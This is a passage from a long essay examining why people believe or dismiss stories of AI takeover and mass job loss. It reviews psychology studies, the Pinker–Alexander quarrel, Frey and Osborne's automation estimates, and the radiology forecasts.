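The view that the stories meet psychological needs could easily apply to Kurzweil's readers, and to a young engineer who joins an AI laboratory to make sure that the future goes well. It fits Yudkowsky poorly, since he expects no utopia and thinks his side is losing. It fits the forecasters who give probabilities even less well, because someone looking for relief from uncertainty would be unlikely to find it in a one-in-four chance of extinction.

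A story about the end of the world can also make life seem meaningful. *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs* (Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge, 2019) tested this by threatening people's sense of meaning and then measuring their agreement with "doomsday preppers", who stockpile food and supplies for a collapse. The effect depended on how cynical the participants were. This was a conference poster about preppers, so it gives the idea only slight support.

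The idea that people believe these stories because they want to feel important leads to a clearer prediction: people will believe a story most strongly when it gives them a leading role. AI safety researchers tend to take superintelligence seriously, and in the takeover story they are among the few people who can save the world. But people who already believed the story had a good reason to become AI safety researchers. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to find out what these researchers believed before they chose the career.

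In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2025) tried to explain why some people who know a lot about AI warn of extinction. Some of the motives he describes are commercial, such as entrepreneurs using the supposed danger to interest investors. A reader commenting on the political writer Richard Hanania's site made the charge about importance more crudely, saying that doom talk raises the status of people on the edges of AI. As evidence, the commenter said that people who really feared death by AI would be paralyzed. But Billet's research suggests that people who expect the end soon tend to want more action.

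The need these stories meet most openly is the wish not to die. If fear of death makes Moravec and Kurzweil's promise of uploading attractive, people who fear death most should find uploading most plausible, and people who already expect to live on in some other way should need it less. In a related experiment with 80 participants, described by PsyPost, strong believers in an immortal soul were less likely to agree with an article about the end of the world after a questionnaire had reminded them of symbolic immortality, which usually means living on through one's children or work. The researchers repeated the experiment with 144 people, some of whom thought instead about their own death or about severe dental pain. The results fit the idea that one form of immortality can substitute for another, but the samples were small and the experiments were not about uploading.

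Fear of death also explains the happy stories much better than the grim ones, because a person who badly wanted to live forever would have a strong motive to disbelieve that AI will kill everyone in 2030. Such a person might instead worry more because they have more to lose. But the theory fits either reaction unless it predicts in advance which one will occur.

### The end of the world in general

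The largest recent study in this area is *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), by Billet, White and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They used six pilot studies of 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States to build a questionnaire. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, Mainline and Evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

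The questionnaire has 25 items and measures five dimensions of belief, which Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, explains:

- how close the end is
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the person has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9 percent of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Younger people were generally more likely to agree. Gender explained less than 2 percent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs, so these beliefs are not peculiar to men.

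The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending 10 percent of American GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in perceived severity and 16 percent in tolerance. Fifteen percent is equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.4, which is large for a study of attitudes, though 85 percent of the variation remains unexplained. StudyFinds compares these figures with one of less than 6 percent for political conservatism, but that figure measures how well politics predicts end-of-world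 beliefs, so the comparison doesn't show that such beliefs predict views of risk better than politics does.

People who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. People who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet said that those who expect the end soon "care deeply" about the future, contrary to earlier research. The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be a good thing also supported extreme action to prevent the threats, which religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain.

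These findings are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and concern the end of the world from any cause. Billet says that some people mean human extinction by "the end", while others mean a collapse of civilization, a transformation into utopia or a comet. Someone waiting for Christ's return and someone expecting Consensus-1 would both count toward the 28.9 percent. The technological category grouped AI with disinformation, and only about 280 people, roughly a fifth of the sample, would have been asked about it. Nonreligious participants also felt the end was further off than the religious groups did, and most people on forums like LessWrong are not religious. The study's typical believer is therefore rather unlike the typical author of an AI forecast.

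### AI plots and lonely people

*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025), published in the British Journal of Social Psychology, reports four studies of AI conspiracy beliefs with 1,897 participants in total. Five of the ten items in the first study describe human conspirators, such as governments and corporations that use AI to monitor people constantly. The other five describe AI as the conspirator, collecting information to control humanity.

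The first study surveyed 300 people. Those who thought AI could operate without human help believed more of the conspiracy items (a correlation of 0.32), and those who thought AI's interests matched ours believed fewer (−0.19). How intelligent people thought AI was had no clear relationship with their conspiracy beliefs (0.09). Two experiments with 400 people each then described an AI in a shopping or banking scenario as more or less autonomous, and as more or less aligned with its users' interests. Autonomy raised conspiracy beliefs and shared interests lowered them, mostly by changing how threatening to society the AI seemed. The researchers replicated the shopping experiment in the United States and China.

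These results count somewhat against Pinker's diagnosis. If people simply assumed that clever things want to rule, those who rated AI as more intelligent should have suspected it more. Participants instead reacted to a system that acts on its own and has goals that differ from those of its users, which is roughly what Bostrom says people should worry about. But the researchers found that answers about human and AI conspirators were closely correlated (0.78) and combined them into one score, so the result partly reflects distrust of governments and companies. Believing that AI is already plotting is also different from believing that a future AI might.

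In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) built a longer scale of AI conspiracy beliefs from the answers of 788 Turkish adults (average age 25). Its 30 items cover global control, disinformation, human labor, the arms race and personal relationships. High scorers also tended to be more anxious about AI and to believe in other conspiracies, such as a cover-up of contact with aliens. One item in the original pool was the prediction that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and "eventually become capable of ruling humans". Alan Turing predicted much the same in 1951, and it could come true without a conspiracy. If psychologists label a prediction a conspiracy belief when they write the questionnaire, we learn very little from finding that its believers score high on conspiracy beliefs.

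Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's survey of personality and attitudes to AI among 402 American adults. Half of the participants first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Lonelier and more neurotic people were more pessimistic about AI's effects on society, while people with better social skills and higher self-esteem were more optimistic. Most participants disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". The paper appeared recently, but the data come from June 2023, a few months after most people first heard of ChatGPT. Loneliness could make people gloomy about AI, but neurotic people take a darker view of many things, so the result may not be specific to AI.

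| Study | Participants | What the questions measured | Belief in an AI takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billet and colleagues | 1,409 American adults in the main study | The end of the world from any cause | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,897 adults in four studies | Plots by people using AI and by AI itself | Partly, mixed with distrust of people |
| Lin and colleagues | 788 Turkish adults | Five groups of fears about AI | Partly, mainly in the items on global control |
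| Guingrich and Graziano, in Hedrih | 402 American adults | General attitudes to AI, and personality | In one item, among general attitudes |

### Readers and writers

Nearly all the participants in these studies were members of the public. The people who write forecasts have read far more about AI, often work on it and know one another, and they may have formed their beliefs very differently. Loneliness might make a member of the public slightly more worried about AI but have had no effect on Kokotajlo's beliefs. Among forecasters, worry about AI could even reduce loneliness by leading them to join a close-knit movement.

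Psychologists have occasionally studied people more closely connected to these stories. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) developed a scale of longtermist beliefs and tested it on self-described longtermists. The scale measures whether people think about future generations, feel responsible for them and believe that present actions can help them. A person could score high on all three and still think that AI is harmless.

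The existing research is mostly about audiences. It can help explain why a takeover story spreads, and perhaps why it sells so well. To explain why forecasters believe the story, researchers would have to give the same tests of personality and death anxiety to AI experts who expect catastrophe and to equally knowledgeable experts who don't. Even a large difference between the groups would not show whether the danger that the anxious experts saw was real.

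### Explaining the calm

Psychologists also have many explanations for why some people aren't worried. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 paper on how people judge human extinction, reviews several. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a human extinction. They discount events that seem distant in time or likely to happen to someone else. Research on climate change also suggests that people play down a threat when taking it seriously would be unpleasant or expensive.

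Normality bias, the tendency to assume that life will continue as usual despite clear warning signs, would have the same effect. It is why some people stay at home as a flood approaches. Some people may also need to believe that the world is orderly and fair. *The Role of Just World Beliefs in Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that this belief makes people feel safe and confident about the future. A sudden extinction that nobody deserved would be hard to reconcile with it.

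Professional pride is a more specific explanation. A psychologist who has spent decades studying the human mind, or a novelist or programmer, may not want to hear that a machine will soon do their job better. If pride is the cause, experts should be most sceptical about AI in their own field and more willing to believe that it can replace people in other fields. If denial is the cause, the calmest people should be those whose salaries or plans depend on AI being safe. If the availability heuristic is the cause, people should stay calm until the first visible disaster and then change their minds quickly.

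These explanations have the same weaknesses as the ones for fear. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* reports, from six studies, that people's general view of the world correlated with how threatening they found a pandemic. But experiments meant to change that view did not change how threatening people found it. *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness* reviews research showing that seeing the world as dangerous is only weakly related to actual danger, such as living in a high-crime area. This is a problem for both worried and calm people who think they are simply more realistic.

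### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, the fairness of this kind of argument became the subject of a public quarrel. On September 20, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, telling him he had done enough calling people like Alexander "paranoid and preposterous". He accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, including the claims that "we're only scared of AI because we're male" and that people with "unconventional lifestyles" can't be trusted.

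Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate, praised Alexander's integrity and denied having called him names. He stood by calling most extinction scenarios "preposterous" and wrote that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", but answered his arguments before discussing his honor.

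Pinker is right to distinguish criticizing an idea from criticizing a person, but this defends only part of what he says. Calling the scenario preposterous criticizes an idea, while telling people they believe it because they are projecting male ambition is a comment about them, even if it is meant politely. The projection argument also includes a claim about machines, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, which anyone can assess without knowing who fears AI or why. Alexander's complaint is strongest against the remarks about sex and lifestyle, which contain no such claim.

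The dispute about intelligence shows that objecting to an idea is much more useful than explaining why people believe it. Pinker objects that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. In an email exchange with Pinker, Hanania suggested that long arguments over IQ may have primed people to see intelligence as a single scale. Alexander replies that psychologists have found that mental abilities tend to rise and fall together in rats and across primate species, and that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets. Whether he is right depends on the data, so Hanania's guess about where the idea came from hardly matters.

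Alexander also gives a psychological explanation for Pinker's position. After listing Pinker's past doubts about AI progress, he writes that Pinker now seems to be "just being stubborn". The list is relevant because readers can check it against what happened, but the accusation of stubbornness adds nothing to it.

In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with the mass killing in *AI 2027* and Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, from one in five to one in three. Pinker called such estimates "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The joke could be a testable claim. If the estimates are moods, the same forecaster should give different answers on good and bad days, and new evidence should hardly change them. "Preposterous"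 is also an estimate of probability, so the same test should apply to it.

Robbins, who wrote the piece in Ayn Rand's voice, points out that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. They presumably disagree about how strict the rules should be, since a one-in-four risk of extinction would justify far more expensive precautions than a preposterous risk would.

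## The view that forecasters do not know the work they say will vanish

People in ordinary trades say that those predicting the end of office work have never done most of it and don't know what it involves. This complaint is easier to check than Pinker's and Alexander's theories about why the other is wrong, since neither can observe the other's thinking.

Leslie (2025), in *5 Reasons There Won't Be an AI Jobs Apocalypse*, makes this complaint about Amodei's prediction. Leslie, a British writer who spent many years in advertising, thinks AI executives are sincere rather than just promoting their products. But he also thinks they are "way out of their lane". In his view, they understand AI systems but are not experts in economics or psychology, and they know little about most of the industries they expect to transform.

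### The missing part of the job

The argument behind the complaint has five steps:

1. To predict whether AI will replace the people in an occupation, a forecaster describes the occupation as a list of tasks.
2. The list omits much of what experienced workers know and do without remarking on it.
3. AI is worse at the omitted work than at the listed work.
4. The forecaster works out how many of the listed tasks AI can do, and treats the result as a share of the whole job.
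5. So the forecast overstates how much of the job AI can replace.

Critics often leave out step 3, but the argument fails without it. If AI could easily do the omitted work too, an incomplete list would not weaken the forecast.

Tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words, is the main reason to believe step 3. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, he described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees a heart, some ribs and a few blotches, and suspects that the experts are making up the rest. After weeks of looking at new pictures while the experts talk, the student begins to see lungs, then scars and signs of disease, though nobody has given the student a rule for seeing them.

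The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in the early 1970s among physicists trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of the laboratories he studied got the laser working from written descriptions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had contact with somebody who had already built one. Some of the builders didn't know which details mattered, such as the length of an electrical lead. Collins later argued that machines could in principle master bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle, but would have much more trouble with what people learn by living in a society, such as how to ride in traffic.

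Leslie adds that experts underrate what they know. When he consults on advertising projects and can't think of anything to say, he says something that seems banal to him, and people often treat it as a remarkable insight. His years in the trade have become a kind of common sense he no longer notices. He thinks this knowledge helps people see when a client is asking the wrong question, a skill that would rarely appear in a list of tasks. If Leslie is right, a forecaster can't correct the list just by asking practitioners to write it.

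Even someone who runs a business can miss how complicated its work is. Leslie recalls that in 2017 Elon Musk filled Tesla's California factory with robots and conveyor belts, and productivity fell. Musk had to remove many of the robots and bring people back.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

The most famous forecast based on task lists is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. They estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Other researchers applied their risk scores to countries from Finland to South Africa.

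Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, an online database developed for the US Department of Labor. It describes the tasks in each occupation and rates occupations on standard scales, such as how much manual dexterity they require. From 702 occupations, they chose the 70 they felt most confident about. They read the descriptions with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop in Oxford's engineering department, and gave each occupation a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant that existing technology could do every task in the job, given enough data. They called this "eyeballing". Accountants, loan officers, taxi drivers and dishwashers were among the 37 that got a 1. Surgeons, clergy, physicists and hairdressers got a 0.

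To score the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O*NET scales for abilities and conditions that they thought would hold machines back. Three concerned physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped spaces), two creativity (originality and fine arts), and four social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They then trained a statistical model on the 70 labeled occupations, so that it learned which combinations of ratings went with a 1. The model gives each occupation a score, f, and turns it into a probability:

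P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 percent. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 70 percent as high-risk. They got the 47 percent by adding up everyone who worked in those occupations in 2010.

They also tested the model by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. It scored nearly 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows only that the labels followed a pattern. A model of this kind can compensate for an occasional wrong label, but if the whole group misunderstood office work in the same way, it would repeat the misunderstanding in its predictions for hundreds of other jobs.

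Frey and Osborne were more careful than the headlines about their work suggested. They warned that subjective labels can lead a researcher into "subconsciously rigging the data", and hoped the nine scales would reduce this risk. They also said they were not forecasting how the mix of occupations would change.

### Coelli and Borland's check

In *Behind the headline number*, University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019) examined the method stage by stage. They could not see how anyone who had read the task list for accountants and auditors could label the job fully automatable. The list includes interviewing workers, advising managers and designing accounting systems. They wrote in The Conversation that the labelers were experts in machine learning but not in the jobs.

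The labelers also had to assume that the data a machine would need was available, but collecting information is a large part of many jobs. In 12 of the 13 professional and technical occupations that got a 1, O*NET rates "getting information" as average or above in importance and difficulty. Coelli and Borland also suspect that technologists expect technology to have large effects, much as surgeons tend to overrate surgery.

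Two of Coelli and Borland's objections do not concern expertise. Frey and Osborne had called dexterity an obstacle to automation, but their model gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that need more of it. The share of workers they put at high risk also depends heavily on an arbitrary cut-off. By Coelli and Borland's figures, that share would be 64 percent with a cut-off of 50 percent and 31 percent with a cut-off of 90 percent.

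Other economists used workers' descriptions of their own tasks and concluded that only 9 percent of American jobs were at risk. Frey told the New Statesman that these critics had not published enough data to show that differences between workers in the same occupation explained the gap between their estimate and his. He said his study remained "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". Coelli and Borland agree with him about the gap. They think the lower figure is mostly a result of crude data, which lumped all occupations into 39 groups.

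Coelli and Borland then compared Frey and Osborne's predictions with what happened to American employment between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the full set of probabilities, occupations with higher ones grew significantly more slowly. But economists already had a simpler way to sort jobs, by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or mental. Once Coelli and Borland took this into account, the probabilities added no predictive power that they could detect. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, while the other groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had put at high risk, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

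Five years is a short test of a forecast about the next decade or two, and the test ended before ChatGPT existed. Coelli and Borland's favorite example is also out of date. They wrote in 2019 that interpreting information was usually regarded as beyond AI, but people now ask language models to interpret company accounts every day. The labelers also made the opposite mistake by giving physicists a 0 (not automatable) and dishwashers a 1 (automatable). AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, while restaurants still pay people to wash dishes. The labelers misjudged the future of machine learning, their own subject, as well as the jobs.

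### Exposure scores

Newer studies often use an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's listed work a technology could do. Researchers take a list of tasks, usually from O*NET, have people or a language model rate each one, and combine the ratings. If AI could do 12 of 20 equally important tasks, the score would be 60 percent. The score doesn't show whether the worker will be fired, get a raise or do twice as much work.

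In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in May 2026 that predicting how exposed jobs are to AI is "mostly impossible". He pointed out that anyone who scored jobs for exposure to computers in the 1970s would have put accountants near the top. Accountants with VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, could finish a month's project in a few days. Yet the number of accountants kept growing, partly because of new regulations and partly because companies wanted more analysis, and different kinds, once it became cheaper.

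Journalists would have scored low for exposure to the internet, because it barely changed what makes a good journalist. But the internet destroyed the local monopolies on classified advertising that had paid their salaries. Similarly, nobody scoring jobs for exposure to smartphones in 2005 would have thought of taxi drivers, because nobody had imagined Uber.

Evans also thinks a database can't describe a job properly even if nothing changes. He noticed that O*NET treats administering a family trust and running a desk at a quantitative hedge fund as comparable jobs. It lists the old spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 among the software they need, but not Bloomberg, which traders use. He quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who says people know how complicated their own field is but forget that others are complicated too. They see AI produce slides and decide it will replace consultants,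 though clients don't pay consultants for slides.

The examples are good, but they count against using exposure scores to predict employment, not against the scores themselves, since computers did take over accountants' arithmetic. "Mostly impossible" is also too strong. Evans considers the reply that repetitive clerical jobs are generally the most exposed, and answers that nobody knows whether the exceptions outweigh this general pattern. Coelli and Borland's figures suggest that they did not in those five years, when routine office jobs grew much more slowly than the rest. A rough forecast about broad groups of jobs can therefore be right even when precise scores for each occupation predict poorly.

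### Hinton and the radiologists

Radiology should have been an easy case for the forecasters. The images are digital, much of the work is recognizing patterns, and researchers can check a program's answers against a confirmed diagnosis. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling. He remembers that two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and that neither objected.

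Ten years later, the United States has about 10 percent more radiologists, according to an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Government statisticians expect radiology jobs to grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, faster than the average for all occupations, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

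Hospitals had plenty of AI to choose from during this time. By early 2026, American regulators had approved 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology.

Hinton's advice may have done some harm. A radiologist in training wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that several acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions, when some hospitals had months-long scan backlogs. In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to read most images together. This forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't justify his original advice, which was about whether young doctors should enter the profession.

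Gans separates two claims that Hinton combined. Hinton predicted that AI would be able to make diagnoses from images, which was within his expertise. He also advised people to stop training radiologists, but that advice also depended on hospitals, law, insurance and the demand for scans, about which he had no special knowledge. When Gans and his colleagues studied the job for a book on the economics of AI, they found several roles that people would keep at least for a while, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the machine.

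The distinction is useful, though a little generous to Hinton. Mousa shows in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that Hinton's prediction about diagnosis was also too optimistic. Some programs beat radiologists on tests, but most could look for only one condition in one type of image. A program's accuracy could drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

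### How radiologists spend their hours

Nearly everyone who retells this story says that radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time reading images. The figure comes from a Vancouver-area study, which Yee (2013) described in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*. In autumn 2012 an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals for about 154 hours. They spent 36.4 percent of the time interpreting images and 12.7 percent deciding how to carry out scans other doctors had ordered. They spent another 43.8 percent on other work, including procedures, teaching, meetings and talking to colleagues, and the rest on personal time. Someone interrupted them about six times an hour.

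That is a small study to rely on so heavily. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025), a radiologist who directs an AI center at Stanford, averaged it with a study of a trainee specialist at an academic hospital and estimated that performing and interpreting scans takes 66.7 percent of a radiologist's time. His figure includes procedures, so it isn't quite comparable with the 36 percent. He also tried 80 percent, because both studies leaned toward teaching hospitals. In his averages, communicating with patients takes only 0.2 percent of the time, which weakens the argument that radiologists' contact with patients protects their jobs from AI. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and hardly meet patients. A typical radiologist probably spends well over 36 percent of their time on scans.

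The share matters because it limits how many radiologists AI could replace. Suppose AI removes a share s of the hours that each case takes, while the number of cases grows by a share g. Hospitals then need (1 − s)(1 + g) times as many hours as before. They need fewer only if that product is below 1, which means that

g < s / (1 − s)

If AI did all the image reading in the Vancouver study and nobody had to check it, s would be 0.36. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if cases grew by less than about 56 percent (0.36 / 0.64). The table gives the result for other values.

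| What AI takes over | Hours saved per case | Growth in cases that keeps staffing level |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the reading in the Vancouver study | 18% | 22% |
| Langlotz's main projection for the next five years | 33% | 49% |
| All of the reading in the Vancouver study | 36% | 56% |
| All performing and interpreting in Langlotz's averages | 67% | 200% |

A difference of a few percentage points in the share of time would matter little, but the gap between 36 and 67 percent matters a great deal. If 67 percent is right and AI someday does all of that work, the number of scans would have to triple to keep everyone employed.

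Demand can grow quickly when scans get easier. Mousa gives the example of hospitals replacing film with digital images in the early 2000s. At one Vancouver hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year, and nobody lost a job. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 percent, as doctors ordered scans they would once have considered too slow.

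Langlotz expects this to happen again. He projects that AI could cut radiologists' hours by 33 percent in five years, with a range from 14 to 49 percent, mostly by drafting reports and by clearing normal X-rays and mammograms without a human reader. He concludes that growth in scans will more than offset the cut, but his own figures don't quite support this. He says the volume of CT and similar scans has nearly doubled in a decade. At that rate, it would grow about 41 percent in five years, and the hours needed would still fall by roughly 6 percent (0.67 × 1.41 ≈ 0.94). The present shortage of radiologists could absorb a drop of that size, and Langlotz says the real savings will probably be smaller than he projects. But the margin is much smaller than optimistic retellings suggest.

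AI can also add to the work. Langlotz told Imaging Technology News, in *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), that programs that flag abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which flags are false. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future*, a 2021 review of imaging research, found that in more than 86 percent of the AI studies it covered, the AI would have increased radiologists' workload if hospitals had adopted it.

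### What the radiology case supports

Smith (2025) concludes in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* that the people who build AI models "don't actually know what radiologists do". John Mongan, a radiologist who also works on AI, similarly told The Penn Gazette for *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology.

This is only part of the explanation. Public insurers such as Medicare pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mousa found malpractice insurers that refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Neither rule concerns tacit knowledge. A forecaster who knew a radiologist's daily work in detail, but not how hospitals get paid, could have made the same mistake as Hinton.

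The rules also make radiology a poor guide to other jobs. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. If the canary dies, the cause may or may not be gas, but if it lives, the air is fine. Because radiologists' jobs looked so exposed, he takes their survival as a good sign for everyone else. But the rules protect radiologists. The law doesn't require a licensed human to sign off on marketing copy or most software, so people who produce those could lose their jobs even while radiologists prosper.

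### Replies on behalf of the forecasters

Radiologists earn about half a million dollars a year, which gives them a reason to believe that no machine can replace them and their employers a reason to believe the opposite. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replied that AI isn't ready to replace them in any meaningful or scalable way. Since both sides have a stake, their opinions are weaker evidence than data on how hospitals perform with and without radiologists.

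People who know a job well can still misjudge what a new machine can do. Smithsonian Magazine reports that radiologists sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes wrongly dismiss it. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists whose software marked suspicious areas found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the software found 68 percent. Many seem to have assumed that a film without marks was clean. Practitioners' impressions can also go out of date quickly. The trainee in The New Republic had one "rudimentary" AI program to work with in 2024.

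A deeper reply is that general methods have often beaten specialist knowledge. Rich Sutton, who was on stage with Hinton in 2016, argued this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs built on what human experts knew eventually lost to simpler methods that used far more computing power. Evans unintentionally gives another example when he compares job descriptions to expert systems, older AI programs for which people tried to write down, step by step, how to recognize a cat. Those programs failed because nobody could write the steps down. Machines can now recognize cats because they learned from examples, much as Polanyi's medical student did, without anyone putting the knowledge into words.

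This is a serious problem for step 3 of the argument. Reading an X-ray is the textbook case of tacit knowledge, and it was one of the first parts of the radiologist's job that AI learned to do. The things that protected radiologists, such as taking phone calls and being legally responsible, were often easy to describe. Leslie says he doesn't know where AI would pick up experts' implicit knowledge. One possible source is the records experts leave. Hospitals have millions of X-rays with reports attached, and programmers have published vast amounts of code. Leslie's own trade, advertising, may be safer because its meetings usually leave only a few notes, at least until companies start recording them. The useful distinction is between work that leaves good records, or results that a machine can check, and work that leaves neither.

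Many of the forecasters are programmers, so they also know one trade firsthand. Many AI engineers expect to lose their own jobs first, though they should expect to lose them last if, as Levie suggests, people see the complexity only of their own work. AI now writes most of the code at their companies. They may still be wrong to generalize from programming, where a computer can run the code to check whether it works, to jobs like Leslie's.

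Amodei's prediction was about entry-level jobs, where the argument from tacit knowledge is weakest because beginners haven't acquired much of it yet. They acquire it by doing routine work. The trainee in The New Republic objects to the idea that AI should take the "easy" scans, which become easy only after a person has read thousands of them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suggests that AI "may be eliminating the way in" to some occupations while leaving the occupations intact, though its evidence is mostly about a shortage of the technicians who take the images. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, adds that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. If employers stop hiring beginners because AI can do their work, they may later have nobody experienced enough to check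 what the AI produces.

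## The defence that a belief's origins do not settle its truth

The criticism that forecasters don't know the work is about the forecasts themselves. If AI can't do the parts of a job that nobody lists, the forecast is wrong no matter who made it. Most of the other criticisms are about the people who tell and believe the stories, and defenders give roughly the same answer to all of them. They say that the arguments for AI risk depend on their premises, and that explaining why someone believes the arguments does not address those premises.

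Defenders of these stories accuse the critics of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but benzene does have that structure. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public. The tobacco industry brought this up when other countries considered bans, but smoking causes cancer regardless of who first banned it.

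Believers in the singularity hear similar remarks. After a talk by Chalmers, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote on the website of IEET, James Hughes's institute, that Chalmers "reads too much science fiction", though he also criticized the argument itself. In The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Henry Farrell describes those who hope for superintelligence and those who fear it as two cults, both "accidental by-products of science fiction". He may be right about the source, since Chalmers himself mentions John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution" as a forerunner of the intelligence explosion. But rockets to the moon also appeared in novels before they were built, so an origin in fiction doesn't show that an idea is false.

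Critics often mix the two kinds of objection. Pinker's complaint about dubious assumptions criticised an argument, but in the same passage, which Marginal Revolution reprinted, he remarked that people who worry about AI share a bad habit, "not to mention membership", with the effective altruists. People could share that membership and still be correct in all their assumptions.

### What an opponent has to deny

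Chalmers wrote the argument for superintelligence as numbered premises so that opponents could see which one they had to deny and what denying it would commit them to. His first premise is that people will build AI about as intelligent as themselves. He argues that the brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough that the simulation behaves like a person. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. An opponent could reply that the mind contains something non-physical that affects the brain and that no machine can copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for the strong version that this reply requires.

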